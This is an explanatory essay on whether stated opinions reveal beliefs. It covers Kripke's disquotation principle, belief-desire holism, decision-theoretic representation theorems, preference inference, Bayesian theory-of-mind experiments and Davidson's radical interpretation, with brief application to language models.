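# Can stated opinions reveal an agent's beliefs?

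## What would it take for a statement to reveal a belief?

People learn much of what others believe by listening to them, and philosophers of mind and language have long asked when it is sound to infer a belief from a statement. A *stated opinion* is a sentence that someone puts forward as her view, whether she says "the bridge is safe" or "I believe the bridge is safe". A *belief* is the state of taking something to be true. People sometimes say things they do not believe, and they leave many of their beliefs unstated. The question now also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce huge numbers of stated opinions while researchers disagree about whether any beliefs lie behind them.

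Take an engineer, Mara. A colleague asks her about the bridge on the road out of town, and she says "The bridge is safe." Then she gets into her car and takes the long way round. Several explanations fit both the remark and the detour:

- She is lying: she thinks the bridge may fail and has a reason to hide it.
- By "safe" she means "within the legal limit".
- She speaks for her employer and is giving the firm's position.
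- She believes the bridge is safe, but she is afraid of heights.
- She is only fairly sure, and the detour costs her ten minutes.
- She likes the other road.

Mara believes what she said if she fears heights or likes the other road, but not if she is lying. If she is giving the firm's position, the colleague learns very little about her own view.

### The disquotation principle

Most hearers would infer Mara's belief from her sentence without noticing the inference. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979) states the rule they follow: if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then she believes that p. The letter stands for any suitable English sentence. Kripke called this the disquotation principle because the sentence appears in quotation marks in the first half of the rule and without them in the second. He held that a similar rule covers sincere assertion,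 which is Mara's case.

The rule has three conditions. A *normal* speaker uses all the words and syntax in the standard way, so someone who says "London is pretty" uses "London" to name London and "is pretty" to say that the place is good-looking. Kripke also excludes ambiguous sentences and sentences with words like "you", because a person who assents to "You are wonderful" need not think that whoever reads about it later is wonderful. The *sincerity* condition excludes lying, acting and irony. The *reflection* condition excludes speakers who assent to something they don't mean because they are inattentive to their words or momentarily confused about them.

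Kripke suspected that some astute reader would find a qualification he had missed, but he thought the principle, in its obvious intent, was "a self-evident truth". Nathan Salmon adds "under normal circumstances" when he restates the principle in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*.

Kripke also proposed a stronger version that works in both directions. If a normal speaker is ready to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection, she believes that p, and if she believes that p and isn't reticent, she will be ready to assent in this way. This lets a hearer learn something from a refusal to assent as well. Suppose the colleague asks Mara whether the bridge is safe and she only shrugs. The simple rule supports no conclusion about her belief, but the stronger version implies that she lacks the belief that it is safe (which is less than believing that it is unsafe), provided she isn't keeping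 quiet out of shyness, secrecy or a wish not to offend. An engineer whose firm looks after the bridge could have reasons of that kind.

The simple rule gives the right answer for two of the six explanations, that Mara fears heights and that she prefers the other road. It does not apply if she is lying. If she is speaking for her employer, it is unclear whether she has sincerely asserted anything on her own behalf. If "safe" is a term of her trade, she may well believe what she said, while her colleague reports a different belief. If she is only fairly sure, the answer depends on how sure a person must be to believe something, which the rule does not specify.

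One difficulty is that a hearer cannot tell from the utterance alone whether the conditions are met. To establish that Mara is sincere, her colleague has to find out whether she is saying what she thinks, which is close to what he wanted to know in the first place. The principle may therefore be true but of limited use to a hearer who cannot tell whether it applies.

### From words to meaning, attitude and conduct

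A colleague who hears Mara's sentence and predicts that she will drive over the bridge has made three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

To report a speaker's belief, a listener has to go from her words to their meaning, a step that is easier to notice when the two speak different languages. Suppose Pierre, a Frenchman, sincerely says "Dieu existe". Kripke first applies a French disquotation principle, which gives "Pierre croit que Dieu existe". He then applies a principle of translation, which says that if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the other. This gives "Pierre believes that God exists". Kripke's puzzle relies on both principles. In it, Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie" and, after moving to London without realising that it is the same city, also assents to "London is not pretty". Kripke credits the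 philosopher W. V. O. Quine with observing that speakers of the same language also tacitly translate each other, by matching each word with the same word in their own speech. This is harmless for "bridge", but it may cause misunderstanding when an engineer and a layman talk about whether something is "safe".

He has also inferred an attitude from the act of speaking. Mara could utter the same meaningful sentence as a guess, a joke, a line in a play or a message from her firm without putting it forward as her own view. A liar does put a sentence forward as her own view, but she doesn't believe it.

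Finally, he has inferred the rest of her conduct from the attitude. The fear of heights and the liking for the other road matter at this step, because either could stop Mara from driving where her belief would suggest, even if she believes what she says. Some philosophers also distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means deciding to stop inquiring and to act as though the matter were settled. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's example, a man may believe that his ladder is stable before he has checked it, yet not accept that it is until he has tested it, because a fall would be so bad. Mara could treat bridges the same way.

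A suspicious colleague who infers from the detour that Mara was lying relies on the same link between belief and conduct, but reasons from conduct to belief.

### Belief, credence and three theories of belief

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives nearly the same definition, with two clarifications that matter for stated opinions. First, a person can believe something without thinking about it, as Mara believes she has a head even when her mind is on breakfast. Second, philosophers don't use "believe" to imply doubt, whereas in ordinary English "I believe it's safe" can sound less certain than "It's safe". The thing believed is a *proposition*, the meaning shared by sentences such as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss".

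A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means the person is certain the proposition is false, 1 means they are certain it is true, and 0.5 means they think it is as likely to be true as false. Betting is a standard way to determine the number. If Mara thinks the bridge is nine times as likely to be safe as not, her credence that it is safe is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and she should pay at most 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge is safe and nothing otherwise.

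Lotteries are a problem for the idea that belief is simply credence above some threshold. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize should have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose. Yet many people find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose and regards the question as open. She may also believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. If that is right, how sure someone is of a claim need not settle whether she believes it, or the reverse.

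Philosophers also disagree about what kind of state a belief is, and three views matter most for what follows.

*Representationalism* is the view that believing something means having an inner state with that content that plays the right causal role, so that the person can recall it, reason from it and act on it. Jerry Fodor took such states to be sentences in an internal language of thought, while other representationalists compare them to maps. On this view, behaviour, including speech, is only evidence of belief, because the inner state helps to cause the behaviour but is distinct from it.

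*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in ways that fit it. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe will tend to say so when asked, rely on it in her plans and be surprised if it falls. Many recent dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as felt surprise or inner speech, so a Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges in 1937 could still have believed that they were wrong.

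*Interpretationism* is the view that an agent's beliefs are the ones that best explain its behaviour as that of a rational agent. For Daniel Dennett, someone has certain beliefs and desires if treating her as a rational agent who has them captures a pattern in her conduct that physics and biology would miss, and there is nothing more to having them. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagines an observer trying to interpret a speaker whose language is wholly unfamiliar. On this view too, behaviour is part of what belief is, but the pattern includes everything the agent does or would do, so a single remark is only a small part of it.

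The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an alien called Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can already say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist may well guess the same, but the guess is about what is inside Rudolfo's head, and it could be wrong even if he always acted as if he believed it.

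The theories also leave room for disagreement about how much speech should count. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that an agent's dispositions to use the meaningful sentences of her public language help determine what she believes. If so, Mara's readiness to say "The bridge is safe" partly determines what she believes, as well as reporting it.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

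When a hearer cannot tell what Mara believes, there are two quite different things that might be wrong.

The evidence may fit several incompatible hypotheses, one of which may still be true. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example in which you spend $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An onlooker who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but can't tell whether you bought, for example, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The bag still has definite contents, and the onlooker could look inside. Mara's colleague is in much the same position when he wonders whether she is lying or afraid of heights. He could watch what she does at another high bridge, or ask her again once she has left the firm. Underdetermination is transient if only the current evidence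 is insufficient, and permanent if all possible evidence would be. Even permanent underdetermination does not by itself show that there is no fact to be right about.

The other possibility is that no fact makes one of the hypotheses the right one. This is *indeterminacy*, and Quine is the philosopher most closely associated with it. He gave the example of belief in the essential nobility of man, and wrote that some such beliefs are "not readily distinguishable from mere lip service". Suppose a man says at every official dinner that human beings are essentially noble, but nothing else he does, or would do in any circumstances, depends on whether he believes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains the point, nothing in his nervous system decides whether he believes it, so no test of his behaviour could have supplied evidence either way. Quine accepted,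 however, that most attributions of belief are true or false as a matter of physical fact.

More evidence can resolve some underdetermination but not indeterminacy. Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations of a person may sometimes be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. A representationalist can reply that the person's inner states might still determine which one is correct.

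### How a language model produces text

A language model produces the sentence "The bridge is safe" differently from Mara. The model is a large neural network trained to predict text, which it processes as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It takes in the text so far, called the *prompt*, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The bridge is", for example, it might give 0.3 to "safe", 0.2 to "closed" and the remaining 0.5 to thousands of other tokens. The 0.3 is the probability that "safe" comes next, which is not, on its face, a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is safe. The software then picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The same prompt can therefore yield "safe" on one run and "closed" on the next, unless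 the operator sets the software always to pick the most likely token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "safe" has 0.3 and a full stop after it has 0.5, the two together have 0.15. The prompt usually contains more than the user's question. It can also include instructions from the company that runs the service and the whole conversation so far, and any of this can shift the probabilities. A model trained only to predict text will continue a novel or a forum argument as readily as it answers a question. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they adjust the network further, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it replies in a consistent manner and gives fairly settled views when users ask for them.

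## Why does one action fit many beliefs, and one belief many actions?

Mara's detour does not reveal what she believes about the bridge, because how a person acts on a belief depends on what she wants and what else she believes. Suppose she thinks the bridge will fail. If she wants to get home alive, she takes the other road. If she wants evidence against the builders, she may drive up to the bridge with a camera, and if she owns shares in the building firm, she may stay at home and sell them. If she thinks the bridge is sound, she could still take the detour to visit a friend who lives along it.

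Speaking is an action too, so what an agent says also depends on what she wants. The sincerity condition in Kripke's disquotation principle is therefore an assumption that she aims to say what she thinks.

### Can behaviour define a belief?

Philosophers call this dependence *belief-desire holism*. It is a serious problem for attempts to define beliefs by the behaviour they produce, as Roderick Chisholm argued in *Perceiving* (1957) and Peter Geach in *Mental Acts* (1957). One such definition says that believing it will rain means being disposed to seek shelter. Geach's counterexample was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market as a penance. If he was waiting for a shower to start, he was acting on the belief that it would rain, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

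Adding a desire to the definition doesn't repair it. If the definition says that someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, she may still leave it behind because she doesn't realise that the object by the door is an umbrella, or because she cares more about looking tough. Each condition added to cover such cases mentions another belief or desire, and the definition was supposed to do without such terms. Chisholm found the same problem in attempts to define an expectation by what would fulfil it. A man who expects to meet his aunt at the station will stop waiting when he believes he has met her, even if the woman is a stranger, and will keep waiting if he meets his aunt but doesn't recognise her.

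The argument counts against defining each belief separately by the behaviour it produces. It doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of belief. It also leaves room for defining beliefs and desires together, by how they jointly lead from perception to action, though on such a definition no belief is tied to a particular behaviour by itself.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the classic dispositionalist book, Gilbert Ryle treats a belief as a tendency to act and react in many ways. In his example, someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin tends to say so, agree when others say so, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. A dispositionalist can therefore reply to Chisholm and Geach that an observer should look at the whole range of someone's reactions over many occasions. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't remove the holism, because Ryle's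 list describes a skater with ordinary wants. A skater who wanted to drown wouldn't skate warily, and one who hated the other skaters wouldn't warn them.

Hilary Putnam gave another argument against the link between mind and behaviour. In "Brains and Behavior" (1963) he imagined "super-spartans", who feel and dislike pain as much as other people do but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They still admit calmly that they are in pain. Putnam then imagined a community whose members no longer admit even that. If such people are possible, someone can be in pain without showing it in any behaviour, including speech.

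The super-spartan case applies only partly to belief. People can hide a belief, as the silent Muscovite of 1937 did, but they generally use the belief in hiding it, since they have to know which subjects to avoid. The feel of pain also seems enough to make it pain, whatever the sufferer does next, whereas Mara's belief that she has a head has no particular feel. There would be little reason to call a state a belief if it had no influence on anything she did, said, inferred or felt. A dispositionalist can add that the super-spartan is still disposed to scream and that her training blocks it. Even so, someone with a strong enough motive may hide every outward sign from an observer for as long as he watches.

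### Which reason did she act on?

A colleague who knew all of Mara's beliefs and desires might still not know why she took the detour. Donald Davidson took up this problem in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, he held that a *primary reason* for an action is a belief paired with a desire or other *pro-attitude*, meaning any attitude in favour of something. If a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, that desire and belief together make sense of her action.

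Mara may have several such pairs at once. She wants to stay alive and believes the bridge may fail, and she also wants bread and believes the bakery on the other road is open. Either pair would justify the detour. Suppose she took the detour for the bread. Davidson asked what makes this true, given that she had both reasons. He answered that her wish for bread and her belief about the bakery caused her to turn off, and the other pair did not.

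Followers of Wittgenstein, who held the orthodox view at the time, rejected this. They held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a rational pattern, whereas a causal explanation has to cite a law. Davidson agreed that no strict law connects reasons with actions under those descriptions. But one event can cause another even if the law that covers them uses different terms. Ice on a road can cause a skid, although no strict law mentions ice and skids.

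If Davidson is right, a belief and a desire can make sense of an action without having caused it. Knowing what Mara would have done if the bakery had been shut would help an observer tell whether a particular belief and desire caused her action. Her own explanation may also help, but she could honestly name the wrong pair.

Davidson also stressed that one action has many true descriptions, and that a person may act intentionally under only some of them. The woman who flips the switch also unknowingly alerts a prowler in the bushes. An onlooker who saw the prowler run off might wrongly conclude that she believed someone was outside. Mara's colleague makes a similar mistake if he says she was avoiding the bridge when she was simply driving to the bakery.

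### Deriving credences from choices

Decision theorists have tried to make the inference precise. In *expected utility theory*, an agent has a credence in each possible state of the world and a *utility*, a number for how much she values each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum, across all states, of her credence in each state multiplied by the utility of the option's outcome in that state. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, worked backwards from an agent's choices to her credences and utilities.

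Ramsey began by looking for a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't care whether she gets A if the proposition is true and B if it is false, or the other way round. Then she must think it as likely to be true as false. Bets on that proposition give a scale for utilities, because a prize that she values as much as an even chance of A or B lies halfway between them. Other credences follow from the scale. If she is indifferent between a prize worth 6 for certain and a ticket that pays a prize worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, her credence in rain is 0.6. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that this way of measuring partial belief is still in many ways unsurpassed. Bradley also separates measuring belief from justifying claims about what rational belief and desire must be like, two tasks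 that decision theorists often treat as one.

Savage proved a *representation theorem*. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for instance, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), then one probability function and one utility function together give her ranking of the options. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. This seems to let an observer work out Mara's credences without asking her.

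But these derivations need prizes that are worth the same to her in every state. Suppose the prize is a taxi ride home tomorrow. A rain ticket pays the ride if it rains, and a dry ticket pays it if it doesn't. Here are two sets of credences and utilities that Mara might have:

| | Credence in rain | Worth of a ride in rain | Worth of a ride if dry | Weight of rain ticket | Weight of dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
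| Mara expects rain | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Mara hates getting wet | 0.3 | 20 | about 5.71 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 5.71 ≈ 4 |

She takes the rain ticket on either set of numbers, and finer tests don't show which set is right. If her colleague offers a rain ticket that a machine will honour with a probability of two in three, its weight falls to 4, and she is indifferent between that and the dry ticket in both cases. If he assumes that a ride is worth the same to her in all weathers, he will put her credence in rain at 0.6, which may be twice her actual credence. Any credence *q* between 0 and 1 fits her choices if a ride is worth 6/*q* to her in rain and 4/(1 − *q*) in dry weather.

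In general, multiplying the credence in each state by a positive factor and dividing the utilities in that state by the same factor leaves every option's expected utility unchanged. An option's expected utility is the sum, over the states *s*, of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*), where *x* is what the option yields in *s*. If *k*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) replaces *p*(*s*), and *u*(*x*, *s*)/*k*(*s*) replaces *u*(*x*, *s*), then *k*(*s*) cancels in every term. The new credences must still add up to 1. In the taxi case, the factors are 0.5 for rain and 1.75 for dry weather, which turn credences of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.3 and 0.7.

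Utilities are *state-dependent* if the same prize is worth more in some states than in others. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) showed that the problem arises even when an agent's preferences give no sign of such dependence. In a simplified version of their currency example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning one in the second. If dollars are worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in each is 0.5. Her bets in yen will favour the first case by 3 to 2, because a yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar there and only 1/150 in the second. But if yen, rather than dollars, are worth the same to her in both cases, all the same choices imply a credence of 0.6 in the first.

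Savage's method compares options that deliver the same prize in different states, so an observer can't avoid the problem by counting a ride in the rain and a ride in the dry as different prizes. No option can deliver a ride in the rain on a dry day. The economist Edi Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983), proposed also using the preferences the agent would have if each state had some given probability. With this added evidence, an observer can recover her credences. In practice she would usually have to tell him these preferences, so the method again depends on what she says. Researchers who compare a language model's stated probabilities with its choices also need an assumption about what, if anything, the model values.

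### Does a representation describe a mind?

*Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* defines a pair of credences and utilities as *fitting* an agent's preferences if, whenever she prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher expected utility calculated from that pair. A pair can fit her preferences even if those aren't her actual credences and utilities.

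Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that choices can't establish even that credences are probabilities. Each credence *p* can be replaced with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that 1 stands for certainty that a proposition is false and 10 for certainty that it is true. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather become 6.4 and 4.6, which add up to 11 rather than 10, so they don't obey the usual laws of probability. Every choice stays the same if the rule for choosing now first subtracts 1 from each value and divides by 9. Zynda concluded that an agent who can be represented as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them, and that a realist about credences would need another reason, such as simplicity, to favour the usual description.

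*Realism and representations in decision theory* expands on Zynda's example and asks when two such representations describe different psychologies and when they are merely notational variants. The *b*-values look to me like a case for the second answer — 

much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. The taxi case is harder to dismiss in this way, since rain should surprise Mara more if her credence in it is 0.3 than if it is 0.6.

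Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we cannot learn from representation theorems what credences and utilities are. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow on the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences the same. Holmes is now confident that a certain action will put Irene Adler in peril, and he values that outcome, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him his old credences, which he no longer has. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in these theorems to show that the probability function they construct must match the agent's degrees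 of belief.

An interpretationist could object that Holmes's condition is impossible, because nothing would make his credences Moriarty's if everything he would do is unchanged. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this assumes something about how belief, desire and preference are connected that needs its own defence. They think ordinary psychology is evidence against a tight connection. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Beliefs are also linked to anger, fear, perception and memory, so an interpretationist has reason to hold that what someone believes depends on more than their choices.

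### Why simplicity is not enough

So far the observer has mostly assumed that the agent chooses well. If he allows for mistakes, he has to infer both her aims and how she pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem because researchers hope to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all her rationality and irrationality, including the effects of false beliefs. They assume the observer knows her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every situation, and ask whether he can work out which planner and reward function produced it.

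He can't do so from the policy alone, since for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into π. He might then turn to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she values.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action she values most.
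- She disvalues exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action she values least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a short piece of code can work out π, and a little more can turn π into one of the absurd pairs. So an absurd pair is never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The proof of this assumes a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. They also conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic pair is more complex because it must contain judgements that π does not settle. For example, it must separate how much of what someone will pay for chocolate reflects her taste from how much reflects an irrelevant number she has just seen.

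A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take the planner and reward function that are true of Mara, reverse every value in the reward function, and alter the planner to reverse them back before it plans, the new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about as simple. But it describes a woman who wants the opposite of what Mara wants and consistently fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how opposite beliefs can lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think she will win because Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems so confident. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that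 her decision procedure might reveal which explanation is right, but only to someone who knows what its parts stand for. An observer could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but would again have to make assumptions about how people act on what they want.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes regularly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They point to work that starts with a planner who is rational apart from random errors, then adapts it to someone whose errors are systematic.

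### Inferring beliefs from a player's moves

*Bayesian inverse planning* puts assumptions of this kind to work. The observer assumes that an agent plans fairly efficiently towards a goal, given her beliefs, and reasons backwards from her actions:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

Given an agent's actions, the probability that it has a particular combination of belief and goal is proportional to how likely an agent with that combination would be to act that way, multiplied by how likely the combination was before the actions were observed (the *prior*).

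Suppose a player in a maze walks past box 1. She wants either a gem behind a locked blue door, which needs a blue key, or a gem in the open. She believes either that the blue key is in box 1 or that it is in box 2. An observer starts by treating all four combinations of goal and belief as equally probable. If she wants the locked gem, he expects her to walk past box 1 with probability 0.1 if she thinks the key is there and 0.9 if she thinks it is in box 2. If she wants the open gem, the probability is 0.5 either way. After she walks past, the probability that she thinks the key is in box 1 falls from 0.5 to (0.1 + 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. If he had known that she wanted the locked gem, it would have fallen to 0.1. But if he had also thought it equally likely that she was a perverse player, for whom the 0.1 and 0.9 are swapped, it would have stayed at 0.5, so the inference depends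 on assuming that she is roughly rational.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, used a game like this to test whether people judge claims about belief in the same way. The 100 participants each watched animations of 9 of 18 mazes. The player wanted one of four gems, some behind doors, and knew what was in the closed boxes, but the participants did not. The participants marked which gems the player might want and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" from 1 to 7. When the player walked past a box despite needing a blue key, they judged it very unlikely that she believed the box held one.

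The model's ratings of the belief statements correlated at 0.92 with the participants' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A simpler model, in which the player just moves closer to her gem and never goes out of her way for a key, reached only 0.04. The participants departed from standard Bayesian reasoning in one respect. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more situations than "a red key in box 1", so it should start out more probable, but the participants seemed to ignore this. They rated a statement highly when the player's moves favoured it over its negation.

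In a second experiment, the player could be ignorant or mistaken. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had one group of people write statements about the player's beliefs in 20 scenarios (*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2024). They then recruited 94 people to rate statements about her current beliefs and 104 to rate statements about her initial beliefs. Their full model correlated with the ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.40 for a version without planning and 0.10 for a version in which the player always knows the truth. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 0.52 at best.

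In one scenario the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and comes back towards box 3. Participants became less confident that she had initially believed box 3 was empty, but they didn't rule it out. She might have been sure it was empty, or she might only have thought the key was more likely to be in box 2. Her moves fit either belief, even though participants knew the rules and had only four goals to consider.

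Both experiments measure how well a model agrees with human judges, not how accurate it is, because there was no real player whose beliefs could be checked. They also show how much an observer can infer when he knows the possible goals in advance and can assume the agent plans competently. Mara's colleague knows much less about what she might want. He does have her words, but to use them he must know what she means by them. Davidson later tried to infer belief, desire and meaning together.

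## How does Davidson infer belief and meaning together?

Kurt looks out of the window and says "Es regnet." Anyone who knows German will conclude that he believes it is raining. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked what could justify this conclusion for someone who starts with no knowledge of German or of Kurt's mind. He called this task *radical interpretation*, adapting an idea of Quine's about translation. He thought listeners face the same task with speakers of their own language.

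Suppose the interpreter knows that Kurt *holds* "Es regnet" *true*, meaning that he accepts the sentence. At least two combinations of meaning and belief would explain why:

- The sentence means that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is raining.
- The sentence means that it is snowing, and Kurt believes that it is snowing.

She knows neither what the sentence meant nor what Kurt believed. If she knew the meaning, she could tell what he believed, and if she knew what he believed, she would have a good clue to the meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson: Philosophy of Language*, Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces": what the words mean and what the speaker believes about the world. Mara's detour raised the same kind of problem, but with desire in place of meaning.

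The interpreter can't rule out the second combination just by watching Kurt for longer. If he accepts the sentence on wet days and rejects it on dry ones, she can say that he keeps mistaking rain for snow. If he also rejects it when it snows, she can say that he mistakes snow for falling ash. Almost any meaning will fit his responses if she assumes he makes enough mistakes.

### Interpreting Kurt from scratch

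Davidson's method starts from evidence that the interpreter can collect without understanding German. She records which sentences Kurt and his neighbours hold true and what is happening around them at the time. On Saturday at noon, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near him. After enough cases like this, she may conclude that German speakers hold the sentence true when, and only when, it is raining near them.

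This tells her when people accept the sentence. To work out when it *is* true, she must assume they are mostly right about the weather. That assumption is part of the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should take a speaker to be mostly consistent and mostly right. Assuming consistency helps her find the logical words. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" just when he accepts both "Es regnet" and "Es ist kalt", then "und" probably means "and". Assuming he is mostly right helps her interpret sentences about things they can both see. Davidson considered charity necessary for interpretation rather than a kindness. He argued that if she found no consistency in what Kurt said, there would be nothing for her to interpret.

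She can now write down what philosophers call a *T-sentence*:

"Es regnet" is true, when x says it at time t, if and only if it is raining near x at t.

The logician Alfred Tarski used sentences of this form to define truth for formal languages, assuming that we already know which sentences translate which. Davidson reversed this approach, taking truth for granted and using it to explain meaning. There are infinitely many German sentences, so the interpreter can't deal with them one at a time. She needs a *truth theory*, whose axioms for words and rules for combining them yield a T-sentence for every sentence in the language. One axiom might be that "Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if it is white. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

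But snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. To rule out a theory that implies this, Davidson argued, she has to test the theory as a whole. If its axioms connect "Schnee" with grass, it will imply that Kurt is wrong when he points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". Her T-sentences must also hold in situations that never arise. If snow were blue, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

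Charity allows her to conclude that Kurt is sometimes wrong. Suppose he says "Es regnet" one evening when a garden sprinkler is wetting the window. She could revise her theory so that the sentence means that water is hitting the glass. But Kurt doesn't say it when he washes the window, and he takes it back as soon as he steps outside. It is easier to suppose that he made an understandable mistake than to give his words such an odd meaning. By contrast, if Mara calls badly rusted bridges "safe" whenever they have passed inspection, her colleague should probably conclude that she means "within the legal limit" rather than that she has strange beliefs about rust.

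In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) gives rough guidance for such choices. Agreement about laws and regularities usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what everyone can see matters more than agreement about what people have to infer. He admits that these rules are hard to make precise.

### Beliefs as posits

The sprinkler example shows why the interpreter needs to attribute beliefs. If people held true all the true sentences and no false ones, she could infer what their sentences mean directly from which ones they accept. But Kurt accepted a false sentence, and she explains this by saying that he believed it was raining. Davidson made the general point in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) that belief accounts for the difference between the sentences people hold true and the sentences that are true.

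On this account, beliefs are what an interpreter posits to make sense of speech and action. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis points to Davidson's remark that we have "built" beliefs to play this explanatory role. Ellis also suggests treating Davidson's writings on belief, which span more than two decades, as an evolving conception that he need not have held in full from the start.

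Beliefs are posits but not fictions, since further evidence can show that the interpreter is wrong about what Kurt believes. She infers his beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together, rather than establishing one first and using it to work out the other. As Davidson put it, "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief". Her evidence for the interpretation comes from many other sentences, so how much one statement reveals depends on how well she has interpreted the rest of what Kurt says.

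### Why desire had to come in

By 1980 Davidson had decided that an interpreter needs more than the sentences a speaker holds true. Holding true is all-or-nothing, and she needs degrees of belief to understand words for things she can't point to. Suppose she has tentatively interpreted one of Kurt's sentences as saying that there is a patter on the roof. If he becomes more confident of "Es regnet" whenever he becomes more confident of that sentence, he treats the patter as evidence of rain. She can use patterns like this to interpret more abstract sentences, whose meaning depends largely on what speakers count as evidence for them.

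Davidson's theory of meaning needed degrees of belief, which decision theory provides, but the usual way of finding them takes meanings for granted. An experimenter offers a subject options in words ("a dollar if the coin lands heads") and assumes that she understands them as he does. Davidson noted that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. In an essay reprinted as "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", he proposed deriving beliefs, desires and meanings from a single kind of evidence: that an agent would rather have one sentence true than another. An interpreter might find that Kurt would rather have "Die Sonne scheint" true than "Es regnet" before she knows what either sentence means.

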